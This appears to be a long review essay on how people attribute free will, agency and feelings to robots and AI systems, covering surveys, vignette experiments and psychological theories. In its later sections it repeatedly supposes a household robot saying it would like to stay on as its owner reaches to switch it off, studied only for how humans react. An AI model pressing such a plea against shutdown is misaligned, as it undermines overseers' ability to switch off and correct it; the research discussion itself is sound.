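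The participants also had little time to reflect. Half of those in the first study finished within 2.67 minutes, which leaves about four seconds for each answer. Their answers are quick reactions to the words "free will" next to a photograph of a robot, and some participants might have changed their minds if asked to explain.

### From robot puppies to self-driving cars

A survey question about "a robot" could refer to almost any machine. Ladak and colleagues instead asked 975 American adults about 14 actual AI systems and 12 other things, ranging from a plate to an adult human. Each person saw half of them. They measured agency by asking two questions, whether the thing can make plans and work towards goals and whether it can exercise self-control. They measured experience with two more questions, on pain and pleasure. People answered on a scale from 0 to 100.

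On agency, every AI system scored above a rock (4) and far below an adult human (94). Cicero, a program Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, scored highest at 39, which was not significantly different from a toddler's score. Jennie, a robotic puppy meant as a companion, scored lowest at 22. The order was completely different for experience, where Jennie scored highest among the machines at 17, though still well below an ant. Most of the other machines scored close to a plate and a rock.

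Jennie, the machine that looks most like a living thing, received the least credit for planning and the most for feeling. If looking alive makes people see a will in a machine, these scores suggest that they might see desire, which has more to do with experience, rather than the ability to pursue a plan. This is a guess, because Ladak and colleagues did not ask about desire or free will.

Their ratings also seem to follow the descriptions that came with the pictures. Participants gave ants more agency than any of the AI systems, and more than chickens, which scored about the same as several of those systems. People probably don't believe that ants plan better than chickens, but they had just read that ants work together to build nests, transport food and defend their colony, whereas chickens can lay eggs and take part in social hierarchies. Nearly all the descriptions of AI systems named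 the product's maker and purpose. A person who read that Meta designed Cicero to play Diplomacy could agree that it makes plans and works towards goals without believing that the goals were its own.

Such details may help explain why robots' ranking relative to animals varies between studies. In a 2007 study, participants rated Kismet as having more agency than a chimpanzee. In a later study by Jacobs and colleagues, summarised by Ladak and colleagues, participants rated all eight AI systems as having less agency than a frog, including Sophia, a robot with a human face. The two studies differed in the robots, the descriptions, the way of asking and the public's familiarity with robots, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

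The participants were more willing to assign responsibility. A Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving system scored 55 for moral agency, about the same as a chimpanzee, although it scored lower than Cicero for mental agency. People often treat responsibility as a sign of free will, but this score may not mean that participants thought the car had any. It averages two questions, one of which asked how wrong it would be for the car to harm a person. Someone might give a high answer because she thinks the harm would be terrible, or because she is thinking of the company rather than the car. Few people would think a Roomba could intend harm, yet it scored 23.

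### Fish, mountains and cars

The questions closest to the idea of a will of one's own are in the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which Adam Waytz, John Cacioppo and Nicholas Epley published in 2010. HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists items on whether fish have free will, cows have intentions and insects have a mind of their own, which people answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). Other items apply the same terms to nature and technology. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* quotes one about a tree, "To what extent does a tree have a mind of its own?", and *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* quotes one about the free will of a car.

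There are 15 such items, and another 15 check whether a person rates everything highly. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* gives an example of these check items: "to what extent is the average camera lethargic?"

The free will items cover a fish, a mountain and a car, so the questionnaire could test whether people credit only living beings with a will. Researchers seldom use it this way, because they want to measure how strongly a person anthropomorphises in general, and so they add up all the answers. For example, a person who gives 8 to each of the five questions about animals and 2 to each of the ten about nature and machines scores 60 out of 150, and so does a person who gives 4 to every question. The totals hide that the first person largely follows the pattern of crediting living beings with a will, while the second rates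 a fish and a car the same.

Comparisons between countries also don't show what people think about particular beings or things, such as fish or cars. In *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades*, Germans averaged 38.4 out of 90 on a version with nine items, Canadians 34.3 and Danes 33.3. These averages, about 4 points per item in each country, show that people do not simply rate every item zero, and perhaps that Germans tend to give slightly higher ratings.

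The phrase "a mind of its own" poses a further difficulty, because in ordinary English it can describe a thing that doesn't behave as its user wants. Waytz (2010), in *causes and consequences of mind perception*, gives the example of a car. It seems mindless when it responds predictably to its driver, but may seem to have a mind of its own if it lurches forward while braking or stalls while starting. Waytz and colleagues (2010) argue in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* that people anthropomorphise computers, pets and gods partly to make sense of them. If so, a high rating for a computer may reflect recent trouble with it or a real, if passing, impression that it has aims, and the rating alone can't show which.

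### Living things without a will

People do not credit a thing with much of a will just because it is alive. In the study by Jacobs and colleagues, participants attributed more agency to each of the eight AI systems, including a robot vacuum cleaner and a screen on wheels for video calls, than to a human fetus. They attributed more experience to the fetus than to any of the systems. They evidently knew that the fetus was the living thing but did not think that being alive involves planning.

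Plants would be the obvious test, since they are alive and do little that people notice. But there is no plant among Gray and colleagues' 13 characters, Weisman and colleagues' 21 beings and things, or Ladak and colleagues' 26. The anthropomorphism questionnaire includes a tree, but researchers normally report only the total score. The nearest thing to a comparison between plants and machines is about moral concern. Ladak and colleagues cite Pauketat and Anthis for the finding that people place artificial intelligence and robots further from the centre of their moral concern than either apple trees or murderers. However, people can care about an apple tree without thinking that it wants anything.

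People do not agree about animals either. Neuroscience News' *The Social Roots of Treating Animals Like People* reports a survey in which Christians and Muslims were less likely than Buddhists and Hindus to ascribe consciousness or free will to animals. Agnostics and atheists gave animals about as little free will as Christians did, so belief in a creator cannot fully explain the difference. People with more formal education were also less likely to think animals have autonomy. Someone who denies free will to a dog will probably deny it to a vacuum cleaner too, but the reason may not be that the vacuum cleaner is not alive.

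### Gods and companies

God is the most important counterexample to the idea that people credit only living beings with a will, because hundreds of millions of people believe in a God who has purposes but is not a biological organism. *Dimensional Structure of and Variation in Anthropomorphic Concepts of God* distinguishes between thinking of a being as an intentional actor that wants to bring something about and thinking of it as biological, with a body that obeys the laws of physics. People think of humans in both ways, but they can think of a non-human being in only the first way, as Gray and colleagues' respondents apparently did when they credited God with much agency and little experience.

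Whether God is an exception to the claim that people credit only living beings with a will depends on what "living" means. In the biological sense, God is a large exception. A believer might object that God is alive, as many prayers say, but she would not mean that God breathes or digests. If "living" includes whatever believers mean by it, God fits the pattern, but the word then means something like "being a person", and the claim no longer tells us much about robots. About a fifth of Gray and colleagues' respondents had no religion, and some of them may have rated God as they would a character in a novel. They are unlikely to explain the result alone, though, since 70 per cent of respondents identified as Christian.

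Companies are a weaker exception. Ladak and colleagues' participants gave a corporation far more agency than any AI system, even though the description presented it as a legal entity separate from its owners. They also thought it slightly more capable of pleasure and pain than the robotic puppy. But living people make a corporation's plans and suffer its losses. Someone who says that a company wants to close a factory may mean that its directors do. Similarly, "the app wants my location" may refer to the firm that made the app. To credit a company with a will of its own, a person would have to think that the aim starts in the company itself and not in anyone who works there. The ratings do not show whether the participants thought so.

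### Beyond American raters

Most of these ratings come from adults in the United States, and nearly all of Weisman and colleagues' participants were paid a few cents to answer on an online platform. Weisman later led a study with adults and children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* cites it as evidence that people in diverse cultures distinguish bodily sensations from cognition. How people classified social emotions varied more between countries. So the idea of something that thinks but does not feel hunger is probably not unique to Americans, and people in other countries could also see robots this way. Whether people in all these places would group free will with bodily sensations is a separate question.

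In *Conceptualizing agency* (2017), Bethany Ojalehto, Douglas Medin and Salino García compared how American college students and Ngöbe adults, members of an Indigenous people in Panama, think about plants. Both groups expected plants to act in ways that serve a goal, but the Ngöbe were more likely to credit plants with the capacities behind intentional action. The researchers argue that the Ngöbe infer agency from how things interact with and respond to each other, and not from whether they have a mind. Their answers are compatible with the claim that only living beings have a will, since plants are alive, but they count against narrowing that claim to animals.

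Spirits raise the same question as God, but some people deal with spirits daily. In *Soul Hunters* (2007), the anthropologist Rane Willerslev describes Yukaghir hunters in Siberia who can see animals, and the spirits that own them, as persons with intentions. He stresses that they treat an elk as a person mainly when they are involved with it, above all while hunting it. A questionnaire that asked a hunter at home to rate an elk's free will from 0 to 10 might miss most of this. Airenti makes much the same point about people who curse a stuck door.

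### A better wording

The ratings partly support the idea that a will of one's own is "usually only ascribed to living beings", but "living" is not quite the right word. It includes fetuses and trees, to which American adults seem to ascribe little or no will, and in its biological sense it excludes God. Their answers fit better with the claim that people usually ascribe a will of their own to animals and persons, counting spirits without bodies as persons. The Ngöbe would probably add plants. Planning, choosing and working toward a goal need a separate claim, because people ascribe these much more widely, to companies and, to a moderate degree, to machines.

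On this wording, a robot can be credited with a will without seeming alive, but it does have to seem like a person, or at least an animal. Ratings of a photograph and two sentences of description cannot show how easily a robot comes to seem that way, or what each rater thought about life, since raters weren't asked about that in any of the main studies. The ratings do show that adults start out readily accepting that a machine can pursue a goal, but reluctant to credit it with free will.

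## Stories about robots: what makes people grant or deny free will

Adults who deny free will to a robot may do so because it is not alive. But a robot is also built and programmed, and most people assume that it feels nothing. Real machines have all these properties at once, so researchers cannot tell from ratings of real machines which property leads people to deny them free will. They have tried to separate the properties by describing imaginary robots.

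### How a story can isolate a cause

In a vignette experiment, people read versions of a short story that differ in one detail and then judge the character. Suppose 200 people read about a robot that finds a wallet and hands it in. A coin toss decides whether each person also reads that the robot has feelings or that it has none. The toss spreads engineers, science-fiction fans and sceptics about evenly over the two groups. If the people told that the robot has feelings credit it with more free will, by more than chance would produce, the sentence about feelings caused the difference.

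That sentence may also have an unintended effect, though, by leading readers who learn that a robot has feelings to picture it as something that can die. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, found a similar problem with stories about deterministic worlds, in which earlier events fix everything that happens later. Readers' own belief that events are not fixed affected how they understood the story.

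The most direct test would tell one group that a robot is alive and another that it is not, and keep everything else the same. The researchers who have come closest varied the robot's mind instead, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether being alive matters.

### A soul or a choice

Monroe, Dillon and Malle asked whether people think free will comes from a soul or is a mental capacity for independent, intentional choice. According to Brown University (2014), 197 volunteers from an online platform each considered one of five characters, who broke rules in seven ways, some more serious than others. The character was an ordinary human, a human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, or an advanced robot.

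These characters separate traits that normally go together. The human who cannot control himself is as alive as the ordinary human, so if life were enough for free will, both should have it equally. The cyborg and the artificial intelligence each combine a living part with an artificial one, in opposite ways.

Monroe, Dillon and Malle found that people's belief that an agent could choose predicted whether they credited it with free will, but their belief that it had a soul did not. A robot's lack of a soul therefore probably does not count against it. Still, Flanagan and Kushnir conclude from this study and several later ones that adults generally do not attribute free will to robots. Presumably adults doubt that a robot chooses in the required sense.

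That sense must be fairly demanding, because Weisman and colleagues' participants did not closely link free will with simply making choices. Monroe, Dillon and Malle were interested in *independent* choice, which is close to having a will of one's own. Their stories about rule-breaking may also have made participants think about who was to blame for a choice as well as who made it.

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) later argued that a general belief in free will has little effect on people's moral judgements, because people consider whether the particular wrongdoer could choose. If people judge machines the same way, someone who believes no machine has free will might still blame a particular robot that seemed able to choose.

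### Robots that feel

*When Do Robots Have Free Will*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, describes an experiment in which Joshua Shepherd (2015) varied whether an invented robot was conscious. Participants imagined robots that look, talk and act just like humans. Some read that the robots actually feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate about what to do, while others read that the robots do none of this. A robot called Sal then found a wallet and either stole it or returned it. Participants who had read about conscious robots tended to judge Sal free and responsible, whether he stole the wallet or returned it, while the other participants tended not to.

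Sal is a robot in both versions, so his being a machine cannot explain the difference. However, Shepherd changed two things at once, because the conscious robots could both feel and deliberate. A robot that never consciously deliberates may seem unable to choose freely, even if it has feelings.

Nahmias and colleagues left deliberation out of their descriptions. In their first study, 324 students read about either robots or humans. The robots had computer brains and bodies made of metal and plastic, but only something like an X-ray could distinguish them from people. One yelled when a car door slammed on its hand, another shivered on a snowy evening and put on gloves, and a third stood in a supermarket aisle for a minute before choosing between two cereals. The humans did the same things. Students rated eight statements about the characters' free will, such as whether they could have done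 otherwise and whether what they did was up to them.

In the second study, 278 students read only about robots. Half read that the robots really feel pain, see colours and have emotions, and half read that the robots only appear to. The table shows how far apart the groups were in each study, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The figures are approximate and derived from the published test results.

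| Capacity | Humans above robots that behave the same | "Conscious" above "non-conscious" robots |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Moral responsibility | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Sensations | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Basic emotions, such as fear and happiness | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Social emotions, such as guilt and pride | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Reasoning and reflection | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Describing the robots as conscious raised ratings of their free will only slightly, and the result was on the border of statistical significance. The gap in free will ratings between humans and robots was about six times as large as this effect. Unlike Shepherd, Nahmias and colleagues found no reliable effect of the description on moral responsibility. The students also credited the robots with much less reasoning than the humans, even though both behaved identically. The word "robot" seems to lower ratings of nearly everything, so the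 rest of the gap in free will may not be due only to robots not being alive.

The students also did not fully accept the story's description of the robots. One version plainly described them as having sensations and the other as lacking them, yet the two groups of students differed by only about 0.6 standard deviations when asked whether the robots had sensations. A more convincing description might have further raised the students' ratings of the robots' free will.

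Nahmias and colleagues next used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another judgement, to test which feelings mattered. On the seven-point scale, the students who read about conscious robots rated social emotions 0.40 points higher, and each extra point went with a free will rating 0.37 points higher, so social emotions contributed about 0.15 points (0.40 × 0.37). Basic emotions contributed about 0.11 points (0.59 × 0.19). Ratings of sensations rose most, by 0.91 points, but each of these points went with a free will rating only 0.04 points higher, too little to distinguish from zero. Emotions therefore account for most of the total effect on free will, which was 0.31 points.

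Their explanation is that a free agent must be able to care how things turn out. A robot might smell coffee without caring whether it gets any. If it could be disappointed, its choice between tea and coffee would matter to it. This explanation fits poorly with Weisman and colleagues' ratings, in which free will was associated more with hunger and pain than with guilt and pride. But those ratings compared a beetle with a robot, and few people think beetles feel guilt.

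The calculation also assumes that the students first decided whether the robots had emotions and then inferred free will, but the inference can go the other way. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (2020) reports that how much consciousness people attribute to a character depends on whether earlier causes determine its behaviour, and that notions such as free will and deliberate choice help to explain this. The scale for social emotions also included a question about whether the robots care about what happens to them. A student who agrees that a robot cares about this comes close to saying it has a desire, so the apparent link between emotion and free will may partly be a link between desire and free will.

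Nahmias and colleagues mention further studies, without giving figures, in which most people seem to assume that alien life forms, like many animals, are conscious and have free will. This suggests that being alive matters to people's judgments but isn't a requirement for free will. People may take life as a sign that something has feelings, and so give an alien the benefit of the doubt when they wouldn't give it to a robot. If so, a machine could make up for not being alive by convincing people that it cares about something.

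### Autonomous, sentient, both or neither

In stories about artificial intelligence, machines that feel usually also act on their own initiative. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated feeling from autonomy in four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze came into the room, it turned itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient one felt nothing.

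Each of the first two experiments had about 250 participants and varied one of these properties while leaving the other unspecified. Participants who read that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read that it was not. Participants who read that it was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read that it was not. People evidently filled in what the story left out, and they inferred autonomy from sentience somewhat more readily than the reverse.

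In the other two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, everyone learned about both properties. The description of each property still raised ratings of the other, but now only a little. People seem to expect that a machine that feels also directs itself, but they largely drop that expectation when a story contradicts it.

| Judgement | Effect of the autonomy description | Effect of the sentience description |
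|---|---|---|
| Corion thinks and feels | Higher | Much higher |
| AI deserves moral consideration | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |
| AI may harm people | Slightly higher in every test | Higher only when the story left autonomy open |
| Governments should ban advanced AI | No effect | Higher in one experiment, lower in another, unchanged in a third |

Autonomy caused fear more consistently than sentience did, while sentience did more to make Corion seem to have a mind. Their effects on moral consideration differed little. People might therefore worry about a machine that wants things of its own accord even if they are sure it feels nothing.

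Pauketat and colleagues did not ask about free will in these four experiments, but in an earlier pilot study, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to autonomy and to sentience. Free will came up under both, and life came up under sentience. A person who reads that Corion takes pleasure in a breeze may therefore start to think of it as alive. If she also credits it with free will, she may still be crediting only living beings with a will of their own. The same could be true of responses to the conscious robots described by Shepherd and by Nahmias and colleagues.

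The questions about autonomy included whether Corion can decide its own goals, which comes close to asking whether it has a will of its own. In the first experiment, participants rated the autonomous Corion 75 out of 100 on these questions on average, and the non-autonomous one 12. They had just read that Corion "decided to change their goal", so a high rating may show only that they had paid attention. But most participants evidently did not reject the idea of a computer program with its own goals as nonsense.

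### "It was only programmed"

When a robot says what it wants, people may object that somebody programmed it to say so. This objection is about where the want comes from, and it would apply even if the robot were alive.

In an experiment that Flanagan and Kushnir summarise, Flanagan and colleagues (2021) tested whether people think a robot can depart from its programming. Adults and children aged five to seven heard about either a robot that always played science games because of its programming or a boy who always played them because he liked them. They then predicted whether the character would play a science game or a history game.

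Children and adults expected both the boy and the robot to play the science game when nothing prevented it. When the science game was broken, the children expected the robot to play the other game, but the adults did not. In another scene, the character was playing with a girl who disliked science games and cried when she played them. The adults thought that the boy would take her feelings into account and that the robot would not. Half the children expected the robot to switch games, and half expected it to carry on.

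The adults thought a boy who loves science could still play a history game to spare his friend, but that a robot could not set aside its program. But Flanagan and colleagues varied both the character and the reason for its behavior, giving the robot a program and the boy a preference. They did not ask about a robot that likes science games or a boy drilled by a strict tutor to play them, so the adults may have been responding to the program or simply to the fact that the character was a machine.

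The children's answers are also hard to interpret because a child who expects the robot to switch games may think either that the robot decides to switch or that a sensible programmer would have planned for a broken game. Flanagan and Kushnir know of no research on what children think programming is.

A later study asked children aged four to eleven more directly whether machines can choose, using a Roomba, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and the robot Nao as examples. For instance, the children said whether a Roomba programmed to clean the bedroom had to do so or could choose to clean the kitchen. Children up to seven were more likely than older ones to say that the machines could choose, even when the programmed action did harm. Over the same years children come to see people as freer, so the change isn't a general loss of belief in choice. Flanagan and Kushnir suggest that older children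 may know more about how machines work and so begin to see the program as a constraint.

Children's judgments of a robot also depend on who appears to be controlling it at the moment. In an experiment by Chernyak and Gary (2016), five- and seven-year-olds credited a robot dog with more feelings when it moved autonomously than when it ran by remote control. Their answers were about the dog's feelings, however, not its will.

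One reply to the objection is that human wants have outside causes too. A girl may love science because her mother, a chemist, gave her a microscope when she was six. She chose neither her mother nor the microscope. If having an outside cause means a want is not one's own, her love of science is not her own either.

Someone who thinks programming differs from upbringing can answer that a programmer aims for a particular behaviour and can usually ensure it, while parents can mostly only hope for the behaviour they want. Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one of the main questions in the current debate on free will is whether a manipulated person differs in any relevant way from a person whose actions merely have causes.

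A person can also accept that a desire came from outside and still call it her own. Nahmias and colleagues discuss the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that what matters is whether a person wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. He later emphasised what she really cares about. On this view, the girl's love of science is hers if she cares about it, however it began. A robot's wish could become its own in the same way if the robot could care about anything.

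Nahmias and colleagues' own results give this view some support. In both of their studies, some students read that the robots had learned their behaviour from experience, and others read that programmers had supplied everything in advance. This difference had no detectable effect on ratings of free will or on any other rating, whereas ratings of emotion did predict ratings of free will. However, the researchers point out that the students may have pictured every robot as fully pre-programmed, even when the story said it had learned.

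People also seem willing to apply the programming objection to humans when a story draws attention to outside causes. In research summarised by the psychologist Adam Bear, people who read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything tend to say that nobody in it could be morally responsible. Other studies have found people more tolerant of determinism, but Nadelhoffer and colleagues argue that readers in such studies had not really understood that everything was fixed.

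The programming objection may therefore have less to do with lifelessness than it seems. Calling a robot "programmed" gives a cause for its behaviour, while the girl is introduced without any causes for her love of science. A fair comparison would describe both in the same detail, which the experiment with the science games did not do.

### From imagined robots to real ones

A story can state that a robot feels disappointment, but the owner of a real robot has to judge from what it does and says, and from what she knows about machines. The students in Nahmias and colleagues' first study came closest to her position, since they read about robots that yelled, shivered and hesitated but were told nothing about what went on inside them. On average, they rated these robots near the midpoint of the scales. Students who thought that the robots had conscious experiences credited them with clearly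 more free will than those who did not. The students' own answers determined these two groups, so the difference does not prove that belief in consciousness came first. But it fits the idea that a machine's behaviour makes it seem free mainly by persuading people that it feels something.

Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will*, asked about a machine closer to real ones, an autonomous car whose owner sat in it without touching the steering wheel. The 25 participants answered yes or no to the question "Did the autonomous vehicle act freely?" They were less ready to attribute free will to the car than to a human driver. The added realism does not necessarily make the study more informative, because the sample was small and a "yes" could have meant only that nobody was steering.

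Vignettes show what people will accept in principle. Many will credit a machine with some free will if they believe it chooses independently or cares about the outcome, even if they don't think it has a soul. Vignettes are much less useful for predicting what people will do when a robot speaks to them, because readers have time to think and are rarely surprised. Flanagan and Kushnir note that adults are more willing to treat a robot as a human-like agent when it behaves unexpectedly or when they have to judge quickly. A robot that objects just as someone reaches for its switch both surprises that person and forces a quick judgment.

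## What theories predict when a machine says what it wants

Psychologists and philosophers offer several accounts of how an owner would react if her household robot said it would like to stay on just as she reached to switch it off. Few of these accounts were developed for this case, so their predictions have to be inferred. They differ mainly on whether she decides what the robot is before she responds to it, afterwards, or not at all.

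### Responding without believing

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed the media equation, the idea that people treat computers and other media much as they treat other people. If they are right, the owner hesitates because the robot has made a request and she is used to responding to requests. She need not believe anything about its mind. Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, cite a later paper by Nass and Youngme Moon, "Machines and Mindlessness", whose title refers to the mindlessness of users. They cite it for the finding that people apply various social norms to computers after very little interaction with them.

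Airenti also thinks that the response comes first, and adds that any belief comes later. She points out that owners credit their own pets, but not other people's, with advanced capacities and emotions. An owner's rabbit is the same species as a stranger's, so the relationship seems to shape the belief. But owners also know their own pets better and may have noticed things that a stranger would miss.

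Language may make such responses especially hard to resist. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares hearing a mind in fluent sentences to seeing a face in a cloud, and suggests that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it. It also describes users of the early chatbot ELIZA who read understanding and empathy into its replies. Those users apparently believed the program understood them and were not just being polite to it, whereas the media equation does not require any such belief.

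A bigger difficulty for the media equation is that people often ignore machines that make requests. Drivers leave their seat belts undone while the car chimes, and few people feel rude for walking past a talking advertisement. Proponents of the theory need to explain why a robot's plea to be left on would work when these requests fail. If the plea does work, the theory predicts that owners will leave the robot running even though they tell researchers it has no will.

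### Wants as a tool of prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described what he called the intentional stance. Freire and colleagues summarise it as treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, because for some systems this is the most effective way to predict and explain what they do. The prediction does not depend on whether the system is alive. For example, an owner who thinks that her robot vacuum cleaner "wants" to get back to its charger knows where to look for it.

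People's judgements of robots fit this quite well. Weisman (2022) reviews research on these judgements in *Extraordinary entities* and concludes that people of all ages readily treat robots as agents that plan, remember and reason, while older children and adults widely agree that robots are non-living machines.

However, some effects that researchers credit to the intentional stance may have a simpler cause. Taking the stance means assuming that a system acts rationally, given what it wants. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) discusses an experiment by Wiese and colleagues in which people followed a robot's gaze if they had adopted the intentional stance towards it. Wiese and colleagues thought that people did this by reflex, without necessarily making rational sense of what the robot did.

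It is also unclear what the owner credits the robot with when she says it wants something. Dennett himself held that a system has desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, and on that view she has credited a lifeless thing with a desire. But she may mean it only as shorthand, and deny that the robot wants anything if asked. Either way, she has not credited the robot with a will of its own, because the strategy works just as well if the manufacturer chose all of its aims.

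Unlike the media equation, the account implies that people will stop talking about a robot's wishes once doing so no longer helps them predict what it will do. For example, if a robot says every evening that it would like to stay on but still shuts down whenever its owner switches it off, she should stop talking about its wishes.

### A quick yes and a slower no

In *You, Robot* (2014), Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols argue that the same two processes produce people's judgements about the minds of robots and about minds in general. As Sytsma explains in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, a fast, automatic process classifies something as an agent because it has a face, responds to what others do or moves in a distinctive way. This inclines people to credit it with a wide range of mental states, including pain. Slower reflection can then overrule the impression.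 On this account, the owner would feel for a moment that the robot wants something, and then remember that it is a machine.

The best evidence for the fast impression comes from a timed task in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (Arico, Fiala and colleagues, 2011). People answered as quickly as they could whether insects, plants, artefacts and other things had various mental states. They took longer to deny conscious states to the kinds of things that typically have eyes, move distinctively or interact. They may have needed the extra time to suppress a first impression, but they may also have been less sure, since it is harder to say whether an ant feels anything than whether a spoon does.

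The account has trouble explaining how people judge robots. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery told people about Jimmy, a simple robot with a camera, wheels and two grasping arms, which picked out a box of the right colour. Most people without training in philosophy accepted that Jimmy saw red but denied that it felt pain. If the fast process inclines people to say that Jimmy both saw red and felt pain, something must have blocked only the judgement about pain.

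Fiala, Arico and Nichols replied that the participants had time to reflect, and said "saw" only because they had no other way to report that the robot, Jimmy, had registered the colour. They let people choose from several statements, including that Jimmy "detected green" and "identified the green box". With these options, only 7 of 25 people (28 per cent) agreed that Jimmy saw green, compared with 16 of 28 (57 per cent) for Timmy, an ordinary student who did the same task.

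Sytsma found it odd that only half the participants agreed that Timmy had detected green, since he could not have done the task otherwise. He suspected that the contrast between "saw green" and "identified the green box" put people off. When he repeated the study with 90 people, 42 per cent agreed that Jimmy saw the colour and 67.5 per cent that Timmy did. When he then reworded every statement to refer to the box, slightly more than half agreed that Jimmy saw it.

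Reflection did not seem to make people withdraw that answer. In earlier studies by Sytsma and Machery, people's scores on a test of reflective thinking did not correlate with what they said about Jimmy. Other research suggests that reading from a very poor printout makes people think more carefully, but most people who read the story that way still said that Jimmy saw the colour.

So if reflection does correct a first impression of robots, it seems to lead people to deny that robots feel pain but not that they see. Reflection might or might not lead people to deny that robots want things. Adults' ratings of many capacities put desires close to hunger and pain, which suggests that it would, and that the owner would hesitate and afterwards deny that the robot wanted anything. Sytsma accepts that his results don't bear on the fast process, because they concern considered answers. But this also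 makes the account hard to refute, because it can accommodate almost any denial people make when they have time to think. A fair test therefore has to collect answers under time pressure.

### A quick no and a slower yes

Baker, Levin and colleagues propose roughly the reverse order, which they call selective attribution. On their account, people begin with a sharp distinction between agents and machines, and relax it only if they find a reason to on further thought. They point out that infants already distinguish living from non-living things, and that preschoolers can learn that a robot moved by remote control is not acting for itself. It would be surprising if adults had no such distinction ready to use.

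In earlier experiments, Levin and colleagues gave adults a version of Woodward's two-toy task. Participants predicted whether a person, a computer or a robot would choose the same object again after the objects had changed places, as an agent with a goal would. They distinguished humans strongly from both machines, even if the robot had a human shape or reached like a person. They credited the robot with more of a goal only after paying close attention as it made a series of such choices.

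In a related study, people who answered quickly drew a sharper line between humans and machines than people who answered slowly. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that people's first impulse is to credit machines with goals. But the participants set their own pace, and someone who is certain that machines have no goals will answer quickly for that reason, so a fast answer is weak evidence of a first impression.

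In their 2024 paper, Baker and colleagues asked what leads people to relax the distinction. They suspected cognitive dissonance, meaning an awareness that one's ideas conflict with each other or with experience. They ran two online experiments in 2016. In the first, 122 people wrote a few sentences on why someone might believe in God or why someone might not, a task meant to unsettle some of them. They then watched a 34-second film in which a woman finds a door locked, looks for her keys, hears a noise, and turns to see a small robot holding a key ring. The robot moves off and she follows it.

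Participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on five statements, including that it has intentions, that it has a mind of its own and, with the score reversed, that it has no free will. The average was only 2.45. People who reported more dissonance gave higher ratings, but the link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.29, where 0 means no link). The writing task had no effect on dissonance, so the experiment found only a correlation and did not show that unsettling people makes them see more of a mind in the robot.

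In the second experiment, 115 people wrote about either God or whether baseball is America's national sport. This time Baker and colleagues measured dissonance at three points. People who felt more dissonance just after writing, before anyone had seen the robot, tended to give it higher ratings later (0.24), so the ratings cannot have caused that dissonance. A general sense of conflict over the preceding days and weeks was not linked to the ratings. People who had argued against either belief also rated the robot higher, whereas in the first experiment those who had argued against God rated it lower. The reversal appeared only on newly added statements, mostly about basic skills such as recognising objects, and the researchers call their explanation tentative.

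Judgements on the longer questionnaire also fell into two groups. One group combined free will, preferences and a mind of its own with emotions and consciousness. The other combined intentions, plans and decisions with skills such as recognising objects. Dissonance was more closely linked to the first group.

Neither experiment recorded people's initial views, so neither shows that their ratings rose from a low starting point. Confused participants might also have avoided the bottom of the scale without changing their minds about robots. Dissonance can also have the opposite effect. In another of Levin's studies, among people who worked alongside a very limited robot in a simulated hazardous-materials accident, those with more dissonance made fewer intentional attributions about computers.

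On this account, the owner at first denies that the robot is alive or has a will. If it gives sensible reasons for its wish and acts on them, she may come to credit it with a will while still regarding it as a machine. If it repeats the same sentence whatever she asks, she will probably become more convinced that it has no will. Baker and colleagues argue that people's basic ideas about machines have changed little since 2016. They base this partly on Google searches for "robot", which have stayed fairly steady but are poor evidence of how people think about machines that hold conversations.

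### A peanut in love

A few sentences of context can change a first reaction, so it may reveal less about belief than both accounts of quick and slow judgement suggest. In *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006) measured the N400 in Dutch students who listened to short stories. The N400 is an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins and is larger when the word is harder to relate to its context.

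In one story, a psychotherapist receives a client with emotional problems. Some students heard that the client was a sailor, others that it was a yacht. Among the 24 students in the analysis, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor" in the first sentence, but not by the third, in which the therapist consoles the client. The verb "consoled" still produced a larger response in the yacht stories, possibly because some students had not fully accepted the fiction. By the fifth sentence, the responses to the verbs no longer differed either.

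In a second experiment, students were given a story in which a woman sees a peanut dancing and singing about a girl he has just met. They then found it easier to process that the peanut was in love than that it was salted. The experiment measured ease of processing, not whether the students now believed that peanuts fall in love.

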